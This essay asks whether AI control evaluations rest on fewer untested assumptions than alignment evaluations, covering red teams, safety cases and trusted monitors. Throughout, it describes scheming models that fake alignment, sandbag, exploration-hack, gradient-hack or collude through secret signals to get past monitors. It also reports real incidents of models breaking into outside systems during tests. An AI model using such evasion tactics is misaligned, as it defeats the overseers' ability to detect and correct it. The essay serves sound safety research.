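# Do AI control evaluations rest on fewer untested assumptions than alignment evaluations?

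## What control and alignment evaluations each claim to show

Control evaluations and alignment evaluations are two ways of testing whether people can safely use an AI system that might be working against them. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model is disposed to act against its developers' intentions. A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around the model would prevent harm even if the model is hostile. A group of people, called the red team, builds a stand-in for a hostile model and has it try to cause harm in the planned deployment despite those safeguards. The share of attempts that succeed serves as an estimate of the danger.

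Advocates of control argue that control evaluations give more trustworthy evidence than alignment evaluations. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a 2024 essay from Redwood Research, the group that introduced the approach, states that control is "far easier to robustly evaluate than alignment", roughly because a model can fake good behaviour. Whether that is right depends on what each kind of evaluation assumes.

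Control and alignment evaluations both address the worry that a model might scheme. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. The model must have aims that differ from those its developers intended, hide them, and plan in steps rather than merely react. A model that wipes a database by mistake is not scheming, and neither is one that openly refuses an order. The definition also excludes people who misuse an obedient model. Some earlier writers used the word only for deception during training, but Balesni and colleagues also apply it to models already in use.

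### One coding agent, two tests

Suppose a company gives a coding agent (a language model that can read files and write and run programs) access to its software. Engineers give it tasks, it works on them for hours, and they read some of its output. This is now common. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in February 2026 that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and generating data.

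Suppose someone at the company worries that the agent might plant a hidden flaw in the code. The engineers can test its capability, or whether it could do so if it tried, by telling it to plant one and looking at the result. That instruction would spoil a test of its propensity, or whether it tends to do such things unprompted. To test propensity, the engineers can run a behavioural alignment test, in which they give the agent normal-looking work that includes a chance to misbehave and watch what it does. They might instead run an interpretability audit, in which they look for signs of hidden aims in the model's internal computations.

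A control evaluation is a capability test with the safeguards switched on. According to Redwood Research's *AI Control*, a controlled AI cannot cause damage "even if it is egregiously misaligned", and evaluators should measure the model's capability to subvert the safeguards, not its propensity to do so. The red team usually prompts or trains the model itself to attack, and has advantages (time, tools, inside knowledge, retries) that the model would mostly lack.

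A control evaluation claims to show that a scheming model would not cause a catastrophe before somebody caught it. This is narrower than claiming that nothing bad will happen, since Redwood Research counts catching the model in the act as a success. The result also applies only to the deployment tested, and it no longer holds if the company gives the agent wider access or drops a safeguard. A sound alignment result would be more useful in this respect because it would still apply when the model was given a different job, at least until somebody retrained it.

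### Which part of the risk each evaluation addresses

Balesni and colleagues split the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will)

| Factor | For the coding agent | Evidence that could show it to be small |
|---|---|---|
| P(can scheme) | Could it form a covert plan and follow it? | Capability tests of the reasoning that scheming needs |
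| P(will scheme, given that it can) | Would it? | Alignment evaluations |
| P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will) | Would the plan work here, against these safeguards? | Control evaluations, or capability tests showing that it could do no serious damage even without safeguards |

No probability exceeds 1, so the product cannot be larger than its smallest factor. A developer who can show that one factor is tiny does not need to know the other two. Control evaluators therefore treat the model as certainly hostile, setting P(can scheme) and P(will scheme) to 1, and try to show that the remaining factor is small enough by itself.

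Balesni and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which an AI company wants an agent to prepare training data for other models, but the agent might corrupt the data. The agent can do jobs that take a research engineer six to eight hours. The company cannot argue that the agent is unable to scheme, because it does well on tests of the reasoning involved. It also cannot argue that the agent is harmless, because the agent succeeds about half the time when told to carry out the attack without safeguards. The company therefore relies mainly on control. After several rounds of testing and repair, automated checks miss 1% of the red team's attacks and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those the checks flag, so about 1.5% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) get through. The agent fails to carry out half of these, which leaves roughly 0.75%. As supplementary evidence, the company places the agent in 1,000 tempting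 situations, and it behaves safely in 99.9% of them.

Multiplying the two results would be a mistake. The 0.1% is the share of test situations in which the agent misbehaved, not the probability that the agent is a schemer. A schemer that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could score as well as an honest model. The 0.75% is closer to the factor it is meant to estimate, but only if the red team's attacks are about as good as the agent's own would be. Balesni and colleagues do not multiply the figures either. They rely mainly on the control result and use the alignment result as separate support because, they say, researchers in 2024 did not agree on how to make a strong alignment argument, or on whether anyone could.

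### From a test result to a safety case

A developer would set all this out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other safety-critical industries followed (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) worked out what one might look like for advanced AI. They expected developers to rely at first on showing that their systems could not cause a catastrophe, then on control as the systems grew more capable, and only after that on what they call trustworthiness, which corresponds to alignment in this report.

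A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence because the test took place last month, on certain tasks, with certain people attacking or watching, while the claim concerns real work over the coming year. In the invented example, the control result supports that claim only if the red team's attacks are as capable as those of a real misaligned agent, the red team did not miss a much better line of attack, the agent does not become significantly more capable in use, and the safeguards keep working as they did in the test. The alignment result depends on different assumptions. The test situations must cover the opportunities that would attract a misaligned agent and must look to it like better opportunities than real work offers, the tests must expose any pretence, and the agent's disposition must not change.

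Feakins and colleagues object that one published AI safety case attaches evidence directly to a claim with no argument in between, which hides these steps. More broadly, they argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". On that view, neither control nor alignment evaluations could support a safety case alone, however good their assumptions.

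Redwood Research guesses that if a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1%, the actual risk, supposing the models are scheming, is "probably more like 5% to 20%", because the evaluation itself may have failed. Redwood did not measure this, but its guess carries some weight because it has every reason to think well of its own method. On this estimate, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the evaluation's assumptions are wrong.

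In practice, developers who make such arguments combine both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used alignment audits along with internal monitoring and security controls, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". METR, an outside evaluation organisation, agreed with that rating in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), but thought evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the alignment results. By August, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later report, attributes the increase mainly to unsanctioned attacks on real infrastructure, and says Anthropic raised the rating even though it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

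### Necessary and conservative assumptions

Some assumptions can be false without undermining a finding of safety. For example, control evaluators commonly assume that the agent knows exactly which safeguards the company uses. If it doesn't, it is less dangerous than they assumed, and the finding still holds. An assumption is conservative in this sense if it treats the model as more dangerous than it may be. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* lists several, including that the model is always trying to subvert the safeguards and that all its running copies follow one coordinated strategy.

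An assumption is necessary if the conclusion would not hold without it. One necessary assumption is that the red team is at least as good as the model at finding attacks. If the model is better, many failed attacks by the red team are poor evidence that the model would fail too.

Control evaluators cannot make conservative assumptions about everything. If they assumed the model could flawlessly execute any attack that exists, almost every deployment would fail. So, as Redwood Research explains, they measure how well the model carries out an attack. This measurement makes it necessary to assume that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Balesni and colleagues make a similar trade in their hypothetical case. Giving the red team complete freedom against one of the safeguards would have led the company to reject even protections that worked, so they restrict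 the red team and add separate evidence that the safeguard would hold up against a real schemer. The company thus replaces a conservative assumption with a necessary one, that this separate evidence carries over.

Control testers make the conservative assumption that the model is hostile. Alignment testers are trying to find out whether it is hostile, and they have to assume that it is not merely behaving well for them. Alignment testers can also be cautious, by making the temptations in a test stronger than those in real use, but this helps only if the model believes the temptations are real and worth the risk of getting caught.

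### What anyone has tested

Whether anyone has tested an assumption, or could, is a separate question. Some assumptions have already been tested, but they did not necessarily hold. METR's reviewers noted low-severity misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that the alignment assessment had missed. This finding in effect tested the assumption that the assessment would bring out whatever misbehaviour the model was prone to, and the assumption failed in minor cases.

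Other assumptions could be tested but have not been. A control argument usually depends on human reviewers staying alert through months of dull and harmless output. Balesni and colleagues suggest regular simulated attacks to keep the reviewers responsive and to reveal any decline. A company that does not run such drills is guessing about how alert its reviewers are.

Some assumptions cannot be tested with present methods. Balesni and colleagues, for example, knew of no reliable way to show that a red team is more capable than the model it imitates. They could only list reasons to think it is, such as the red team's freedom to fail and try again.

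An untestable assumption matters only if it is necessary. Redwood Research points out that several of its conservative assumptions are harder to test than the property it evaluates. For example, training a model to measure whether its separate copies can settle on the same secret signal without discussing it might teach the model to do so. Evaluators can avoid this measurement by assuming the model has the ability. In the same essay, Redwood concedes that other difficulties remain, because safeguards often rely on weaker AI models that evaluators treat as trusted, and deciding which models deserve that trust is "very methodologically messy".

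### Three readings of the claim

The claim that control rests on firmer ground may mean that it needs fewer assumptions, that its assumptions are easier to test, or that they are more likely to be true. People conflate these three claims, but one can be true while another is false.

Counting assumptions is the least stable way to compare the two kinds of evaluation. In their summary, Balesni and colleagues list three main assumptions for control evaluation and three for alignment evaluation. In their full discussion, control evaluation needs seven, including three that apply to capability testing in general, and alignment evaluation needs four. The counts differ only because the full discussion divides the assumptions more finely. The whole alignment list could even be written as one assumption, that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests, but this would not make the evaluation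 more reliable.

How easily an assumption can be tested depends on the available methods, which change. It is also a poor guide to how the test will turn out, as the misbehaviour that METR noted shows. An assumption that is hard to check directly may still be likely to hold. For example, Balesni and colleagues thought it might be far beyond the AI systems of 2024 to resist, from within, training meant to bring out their abilities. For someone deciding whether to deploy the coding agent, the likelihood that the assumptions hold matters most, and it can be safer to rely on many near-certain assumptions than on one with an even chance of being false.

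Redwood Research's 2024 statement is about ease of evaluation. A critic could accept it and still argue that control evaluations rest on more assumptions than alignment evaluations, or that one necessary assumption, that the red team is as good as the model, is likely to be false for the most dangerous models. An advocate could agree that control evaluations rest on more assumptions but reply that many of them are conservative and should not be counted.

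## The case that control evaluations assume less

Advocates of control base their argument on the difference between a model's abilities and its dispositions. Engineers can train a model to do something and then measure how well it does it. They cannot use the same method to learn whether the model was already inclined to do it, because the training changes the inclination. Control evaluators only have to measure abilities, so they, unlike alignment evaluators, can use training to deal with a model that fakes its behavior during tests.

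### What training reveals and what it destroys

To find out whether the coding agent can plant a flaw that reviewers would miss, the engineers can let it try thousands of times and reward it whenever a flaw gets through. If it becomes good at this, they know to treat it as dangerous. If it stays bad despite thorough training, they have reason to think it would also fail in a real attempt, since an agent hiding its skill would have had to keep failing on purpose even though the training rewarded success.

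Now suppose they want to know whether the agent would plant flaws unprompted. If they train it to plant flaws, it will do so because of the training. If they penalise every flaw they catch, it will plant fewer in tests, but it may have lost the inclination or learned to recognise when it will be caught. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made this point in a podcast interview, *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024). He said it would be "pretty scary" to have an AI that was once egregiously misaligned and that developers had since trained to stop, because the training might only have made it better at hiding.

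Something like this has since happened in practice. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules before acting. Scheming behaviour fell by a factor of 30, but the models' awareness of their own situation rose during the training. Some of the drop may be a real improvement and some may have come from the models noticing the tests more often, but nobody can tell from the behaviour alone how much each contributed.

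Greenblatt also told Filan that researchers do not know how AIs represent intentions or what would change those intentions. They do not even know whether training on better feedback makes a model more or less likely to act against its developers. It is much more concrete to ask whether a particular agent can get a flaw past particular reviewers, and the possible failure is easier to describe and check for.

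This argument is about schemers. Redwood Research accepts that other faults, such as reward hacking, are considerably easier to evaluate. A model that reward hacks earns a high score by a shortcut its developers did not want. If it has no hidden plan, it has no reason to sabotage the tests, so testers can look for the fault directly.

### Hubinger's four kinds of evaluation

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger worked out the argument from training in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), before Redwood Research published its first paper on control. He sorted evaluations by what the evaluators do to the model before they test it, and asked what they would have to assume in each case to trust the result.

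The simplest approach is to test the model as it stands. Most evaluations in 2023 worked this way, and evaluators used them to test both capabilities (by giving the model a school exam) and alignment (by seeing how easily users can talk it into breaking its rules). The key assumption is that the model does not game the evaluation by choosing answers that mislead the evaluators. The procedure does nothing to discourage gaming, because the evaluators do not train the model to correct false answers.

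Hubinger thinks evaluators will lose this contest as models improve, because some things are easier to recognise than to produce. His example, borrowed from fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody is known to have found the primes, but anyone who had them could check them with one multiplication. A model could decide to misbehave only if it saw those primes. Evaluators who cannot find them could not show them to the model, so they would never see it misbehave.

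The example proves that no set of behavioural tests can rule out every possible schemer, but it is weaker evidence about likely ones. A model that waited for such strong proof would pass up almost every real opportunity to do harm, and a bolder schemer would act on weaker signs, which evaluators might be able to fake. Still, evaluators need some reason, from outside those tests, to believe that the model is not gaming them. Hubinger says that in practice they would probably have to believe that the model has no awareness of its situation at all.

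Evaluators can instead train the model on the task before they measure its skill. One way is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the evaluators reward the successful ones. This suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot produce examples of one. If the model fails on purpose, the training should stop it from doing so. The key assumption is that the model does not engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding the behaviour that would earn the reward. If the coding agent never writes a well-hidden flaw during training, the evaluators have nothing to reward and may conclude that it lacks the skill.

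Hubinger suggests a partial remedy. Evaluators first train the model on human demonstrations of weaker performance, so that it has to produce some of the behaviour, and then use reinforcement learning to improve its performance. This works as long as the model cannot tell which tasks humans could have demonstrated, because then it does not know when it can safely hold back.

The other way is supervised training on matched data. The evaluators collect a large set of questions with correct answers, split it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. The model does not choose which examples it learns from, so exploration hacking is impossible. This method still assumes that the model is not gradient hacking. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in the direction that most reduces its errors, which is calculated from the gradient. A gradient-hacking model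 reasons in ways that influence these adjustments, so that training fails to change whatever the model is protecting. For example, a model might make itself fail badly whenever it detects that its goal has changed. Any adjustment to the goal would then increase its errors, so training would avoid changing the goal.

Hubinger considers this very difficult because the model would have to predict how changes to its own thinking would affect its performance. He thinks people can probably trust tests run after supervised training until models are well beyond human ability, except when models can record their commitments in a database or edit their own internal numbers.

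Both kinds of training are useful almost exclusively for questions about capability. After evaluators have trained a model to do a task, its score shows whether it can learn the task, not how often it would have done it by default. Hubinger considers one possible exception, in which developers train a model to examine its own workings and reward it for finding deception there. Their only examples would be deception they had already found in other models. If the model is deceptive and finds the evidence in itself, it can infer that nobody has examples of its particular kind of deception, because otherwise they would already have caught it. It can therefore stay silent without risk, and the developers would wrongly conclude that it isn't deceptive.

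Hubinger hopes to evaluate alignment through what he calls understanding-based evaluations, which would test how well people understand a model's inner workings. For instance, developers might examine those workings throughout training to make sure deception never develops. He names a key assumption for the other three kinds of evaluation, but for this one he writes only "???", because nobody knew how to reliably measure how well they understood a model.

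### Control as a way to keep using capability tests

Hubinger did not think the gap was urgent in 2023. Most models could not have caused a catastrophe even if misaligned, so capability tests were enough to judge their safety. He expected this to change as models improved, and then developers would need alignment evaluations that did not yet exist.

Control gives developers a way to rely on capability tests for longer. A control evaluation keeps the safeguards on, so a model too capable to pass an ordinary dangerous-capability test might still pass this one. The evaluators can still train the model to do its best.

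Redwood Research recommends a mixture of demonstrations and reinforcement learning for that training, and names two ways the measurement can go wrong. Evaluators will underestimate the model's ability if the model manages to hide it. To prevent this, they need good demonstrations, tasks on which they can verify good performance, and a gradual path from easy attempts to hard ones. They will overestimate the ability if the training teaches the model something it could not do before, though this error is on the side of caution.

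Evaluators also need to know only what the model could do in the planned deployment if it tried, not what thieves could get out of a stolen copy after years of work. Redwood Research adds that evaluators can sometimes estimate an ability without bringing it out directly, for instance by testing the model on a harmless task of similar difficulty or by extrapolating from smaller models. All this depends on how well a model can resist training meant to bring out its abilities. Researchers have begun to test this experimentally.

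Redwood Research could seem to apply a double standard here. It is very suspicious of experiments on how a model's behaviour generalises, or carries over from training to new situations. Suppose a researcher trains a model to be honest about ordinary matters and finds that it is also honest about its misdeeds. Redwood warns that a schemer might have produced this result deliberately, so that the researcher would trust a technique that does not work. A schemer with that much control over what it learns might also be able to defeat the training in a control evaluation.

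But misleading evaluators is harder in a control evaluation than in the honesty experiment. In the honesty experiment, the researcher trains the model on one kind of situation and tests it on another, where no training has forced its behaviour either way. In a control evaluation, the training acts directly on the behaviour that the evaluators measure. To mislead them, a model has to resist that pressure the whole time. Treating the two cases differently is therefore reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about how hard it is to resist training, which could be wrong for a sufficiently capable model.

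### What happens when the model knows it is a test

This difference in pressure is also why evaluation awareness undermines control evaluations less than alignment evaluations. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. A scheming model that recognises such a test only has to behave well until it ends.

In a control evaluation, by contrast, the red team tells or trains the model to attack, so the model will almost certainly notice that something is going on. One commenter on *Why it’s hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* (2025), an essay by Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, had tried to make alignment tests more realistic, but models kept recognising them, often just because the task was unusual. Another commenter replied that this "doesn't matter" for control evaluations,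 because they measure what models can do.

That reply goes slightly too far. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model that recognises a test of its dangerous capabilities may underperform to avoid scrutiny or retraining. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* mentions a small number of demonstrations in which models produced misleading results of this sort. So awareness can spoil a control evaluation too, but only if the model also holds back and keeps doing so while the red team trains it to succeed.

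The difference matters more as models get better at spotting tests. Redwood Research expects this to make verifying that a model is trustworthy harder, and concludes that developers will have more need to limit what an untrustworthy model could do.

### Assuming the worst about what nobody can measure

Training can create the ability that evaluators are looking for, so it does not make every ability measurable. For example, a neural network can easily learn to attack at a steady rate of once in ten thousand tasks. Training can also create secret signals between copies of a model.

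In January 2025, Shlegeris gave a general answer in a Redwood Research essay on conservative assumptions. Evaluators should assume that any property too hard to measure is as bad as it could plausibly be, and test only what remains. In practice, they separate the plan of an attack from its execution. The red team devises the plan, so the evaluators measure only how often the model succeeds in carrying it out, not how good a plan it could devise. The red team may study the kind of work the agent will do but may not see the particular tasks that will count, so the model has to adapt the plan to them by itself.

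Redwood Research is equally cautious about the model's inner workings. It gives no credit in a control evaluation to safeguards that work only if a model represents danger internally in a particular way, although a company might still use them. This is because a red team could build a model on which such a safeguard fails, and nobody knows how to show that a real schemer would be different. The evaluators then need no theory of how the model thinks, but they will underrate a deployment in which such a safeguard works.

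Shlegeris compares his approach to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Cipher designers can seldom find out how much an enemy has learned, but they do not need to if the cipher is secure against an enemy who knows everything except the key. Control evaluators similarly cannot be sure what a model has worked out about the safeguards around it.

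In the same essay, Shlegeris admits that the analogy is imperfect. A company may be far better able to control what its AI learns than the United States was to keep its systems secret from the Kremlin, in which case the assumption is merely too cautious. A more serious difference is that the designer of a cipher can calculate how long it would take to try every possible key, but no such calculation exists for a group of human reviewers and automated checks. A control evaluation therefore also depends on the red team having found the attacks that matter.

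Everyday corporate security is a closer comparison, and Redwood Research uses it too. A careful company assumes that some of its employees are compromised and arranges its systems so that they could do little damage, rather than trying to prove that all its employees are loyal. Redwood concludes that control is about as easy to evaluate as security against human attackers, which it describes as "definitely not easy".

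### How much room developers have to argue

A company that wants to use a model has an interest in finding it safe. If the company is allowed to argue that the model is bad at planning or knows little about the safeguards, someone has to assess each claim, and the evidence is usually weak and hard to interpret. Shlegeris warns that the company might deliberately construct a misleading argument, or run many weak experiments and rely on the few that happened to come out well. If everyone has to assume the worst on these points, the only thing left to argue about is how often the red team's attacks succeed. A regulator could then require every company to follow the same procedure.

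Later writers value control evaluations for similar reasons. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls the rate at which models get past the safeguards "a direct measure" of the remaining opportunity. FAR.AI, which organises an annual conference on control with Redwood Research, argues in *ControlConf 2026* (2026) that control turns safety into a question about capabilities, which is "empirically easier to answer". The word "direct" slightly overstates the case, since the rate covers only the attacks that the red team tried. But outsiders can see what the rate measures and can challenge it by finding a better attack.

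Control evaluations also let a company fix the flaws it finds. If an attack succeeds, the company can change the safeguards and test again, which Redwood Research counts among the method's main attractions. If a developer trains a model until it stops failing an alignment test, the model may only have learned to pass, as described earlier. Repeated fixes can mislead control evaluators too. Shlegeris warns that it is hard to tell whether the safeguards are improving or their designers have gradually learned what the test attacks look like. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using attacks the designers have not seen. Alignment testers have no equally simple remedy, because a model that has learned to recognise tests may recognise new ones too.

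### Shlegeris's second thoughts

By January 2025, Shlegeris was less enthusiastic about worst-case assumptions than he had been a year earlier, and thought that about half of control research should use them. His main reason was that much of their value lay in making safety arguments that outsiders could check, and he no longer expected companies to make such arguments. He had come to think strong regulation less likely, and companies considered that much caution too costly. He thought that if AI surpassed human abilities within five years, it was more likely than not that none of the leading companies would follow a plan with clear evidence that it would keep the risk of catastrophe below 1% a year.

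This doesn't weaken the claim that control is easier to evaluate, because a test can give good evidence even if nobody is obliged to run it. Companies have since adopted parts of the approach. *ControlConf 2026* reports that Anthropic and Meta have published tests of whether their models can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Neither amounts to the worst-case demonstration that Shlegeris had hoped regulators would demand.

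His other reasons do affect the claim. He came to think the method's advantage in simplicity was smaller than he had believed, because evaluators still have to decide which weaker models to trust. He also doubted that most of the risk comes from models that fit all the worst-case assumptions, since the first dangerous models may be less competent. For these less competent models, a worst-case evaluation can lead a company to undervalue cheap safeguards that would work well.

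Assuming the worst can also take a lot of work. In one Redwood project, the researchers needed specialised hardware to calculate an AI's optimal attack rate. Shlegeris found it "basically absurd" to suppose that the AI could work this out in its head, but he kept the assumption because evaluators have to assume some strategy and he knew of no other that was as principled or as hard to distort by accident.

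## The case that control evaluations hide many assumptions

Like Shlegeris, Joshua Clymer advocated control and later had second thoughts. Clymer, the lead author of *Safety Cases*, worked with Shlegeris and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on a detailed sketch of a control safety case. He used to think of a control evaluation as "a magical box" that would turn a red team, the safeguards and some computing power into a reliable upper limit on the risk. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, he explains why he no longer believes this.

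Clymer's main reason is that every step requires a judgement. Someone has to decide how far the red team may modify the model. The red team can't cause a real catastrophe, so it attempts a harmless substitute, such as stealing dummy data, and someone has to decide whether success or failure at that task is evidence about a real attack. Someone also has to turn the red team's score into an estimate of risk. Clymer does not think it practical to settle all these questions by experiment, and he expects safety cases to contain "a fair dose of judgment calls".

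How much this matters depends on the margin of safety. If a model fails at almost every attack, the evaluators can be wrong by a factor of ten and the deployment is still safe. If they measure a risk of 0.75% and can accept 1%, the same error is serious. Clymer thinks control got its reputation for robustness mostly because the models of the time were "toddler programmers". He expects people to be very unsure how well the safeguards hold up once AI systems approach the skill of the best human programmers and work much faster.

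### Outcomes that nobody listed

Balesni and colleagues set out the assumptions a control argument has to make. Two of these, that testing brings out the model's full ability and that the red team is at least as good as the model, raise problems of their own. The others concern the developers' foresight, the test tasks, the people involved, and what happens after the test.

To claim that a whole deployment is safe, a developer has to foresee every unacceptable outcome and show that the risk of each is acceptably low. The 0.75% in the hypothetical case covers only the danger that the agent corrupts training data, and the company has no figure for any danger it forgot. Balesni and colleagues give seven examples of harm through scheming, from sabotaging safety research to manipulating politicians, and call their list non-exhaustive. They recommend consulting varied experts and updating the list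 regularly, but say there is no agreed procedure for making sure it is complete.

The evaluation process they propose doesn't solve this. The red team names a harm and a way to test for it, the designers of the safeguards may object, and a judge decides whether the harm is serious and the proposed attack fair. They repeat this until the red team has no more proposals the judge accepts, so a pass partly means that the red team ran out of ideas. Feakins and colleagues' objection to relying on tests alone applies here too.

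Experience can disprove this assumption, since any surprise shows that the list was incomplete, but a year without surprises does little to confirm it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. It was describing its evaluations in general, so this isn't a measure of how often control evaluators overlook something, but it does show that a leading developer can miss whole types of failure. Learning from such failures afterwards works only if the first one is not a catastrophe.

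### Test tasks and real work

The test tasks also have to resemble the ways a model could cause harm. Clymer found that control evaluations depend heavily on which attacks the evaluators have in mind. If they worry that a model will hide code in a certain type of file, they have to create tasks that involve that type of file. He also worries that the tasks might be useless because models could pursue strategies over much longer periods than anyone can simulate. Evaluators who test the coding agent for a week on a copy of the company's software may learn little about a flaw that it assembles over a year.

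Balesni and colleagues say that settings are hardest to imitate when they involve other people, large systems or long stretches of time. Some abilities might appear only when millions of people use a model. They consider the gap between tests and real use an inherent limit of evaluations, and expect it to grow as models take on more complex work.

Evaluators can even be wrong about basic facts of the test setting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of hacking ability. The company and its partner had wrongly believed that the tests had no internet access.

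Evaluators can avoid the problem of an unrealistic copy by examining the safeguards in actual use. METR and Redwood Research did this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards. To measure how misleading a copy is, though, evaluators would have to run the same attacks on the copy and the real safeguards and compare the success rates.

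### Who wants the red team to win?

A red team that finds a serious flaw may delay a launch that its own employer wants. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying red teamers more for bigger flaws and not tying their pay to the company's success, for instance by giving them no stock options. They suggest nearly the opposite for safeguard designers, such as shares in the company and bonuses that depend on how many incidents occur over the following years. The designers should perhaps also know little about the attacks that succeeded, so that they don't prepare only for those attacks.

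Balesni and colleagues call all this an open problem, and their suggestions cover only the two teams. But a lot depends on the judge, who rules in the hypothetical case that 0.75% is acceptable.

A company could check how hard its red team is trying by planting a serious flaw and waiting to see if the team reports it. It could also have a second, independent team attack the same safeguards. The review at OpenAI came close to the second check, and the outsiders found something new, but we don't know from this whether OpenAI's own staff had lacked the motive, the skill or the time to find it.

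Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, argue that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, so outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws should take part. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". But OpenAI still decides how much they see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

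### After the test

A control result describes the safeguards as they were during the test, and Balesni and colleagues name several ways the safeguards can get worse afterwards. Human reviewers lose concentration when nothing happens for months, the company changes its systems, people discover new attacks, and the model may learn how the company is watching it. Control evaluators already allow for the last of these by assuming from the start that the model knows the safeguards, but they make no similar allowance for reviewers losing concentration.

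The regular drills described earlier would test for this if a company repeated them for months and tracked how many simulated attacks its reviewers caught. A three-week review is too short for that. The reviewers at OpenAI assessed the monitoring as it existed on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review. The changes may well have improved it, but the findings describe a system the company no longer uses.

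Models change as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that strengthening monitoring and containment had become more urgent because of signs of dangerous hacking ability in a forthcoming model and a recent break-in by OpenAI's models at another company. Feakins and colleagues note that military engineers keep re-evaluating a system until they retire it, and they treat this as one of the most basic principles of safety engineering. By that standard, a control evaluation would need repeating for as long as the model is in use.

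A control argument also fails if somebody steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because the thief can run it without safeguards. A malicious insider could also tamper with the model by training it to carry out a harmful plan that it could never have devised on its own. Balesni and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hubinger and others trained a model to insert flaws into code under certain conditions.

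Companies can find weaknesses in their security by hiring experts to try to break in, but a failed attempt is limited evidence about what a determined state could do. Balesni and colleagues say that security has to match the interest of such attackers. Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, counts reaching SL5, a security level meant to withstand the most capable states, among the technical obstacles to such cases if powerful AI arrives soon.

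However, alignment arguments also assume that nobody steals or alters the model, so this assumption does little to distinguish the two kinds of evaluation. An aligned model would stay aligned at first if stolen, but a capable thief could retrain it.

### Safeguards that depend on another AI

More than anything else on the list, the use of AI models as safeguards weakens the claim that control evaluators have a great advantage because they never need to know what an AI is inclined to do. A coding agent produces more work than people can read, so a company may have another model check it and pass anything suspicious to a human. If the checking model is a schemer, it can let an attack through. The evaluators therefore have to assume something about that model's abilities or its intentions.

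Balesni and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with three rounds, and the problem returns in each. In the first, the company uses a checking model that is weaker than the agent, and counts it as trusted because it fails tests of the reasoning needed for scheming. Those failures show inability only if the model was not sandbagging, or failing on purpose. For other tests, evaluators can sometimes argue that a model is not sandbagging because it cannot reason about scheming. Balesni and colleagues point out that this argument would be circular here, because the tests measure the very abilities that sandbagging requires.

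The weaker model misses too many attacks, so the company replaces it with a copy of the agent's own model, which is better at the job but cannot be assumed trustworthy. To check that the copy is trying, the company puts it in realistic situations where it could help the agent carry out an attack undetected. This is a behavioural alignment test inside a control argument, and it relies on the usual assumption that the model does not recognise the test. The company therefore adds a separate evaluation of how well the model can recognise tests.

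The company does not have to assume the copy has good intentions, because the red team may control both models. The safeguards fail under that worst-case assumption and pass only in the third round, after the company adds a check on the agent's internal computations, similar to what an interpretability audit might use. As described earlier, the red team may not attack this check with complete freedom. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet validated such a check in the way their example describes.

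The case is invented, so it can't show how often this would happen. But Shlegeris and Clymer helped write it, and even in their own illustration the control result depends on claims about what a model can't do and what can be learned from its internals.

Shlegeris finds it messy to decide which models to trust, and has since said that the idea of a trusted model is probably not "natural and robust enough" to be usable by the time control is important. He still recommends using untrusted models as checkers. He thinks this probably works very well if the models can't collude secretly, or if they sometimes aren't inclined to. The second condition is a claim about propensity, which a worst-case evaluation leaves out, so he would have developers use their judgement to give it some weight.

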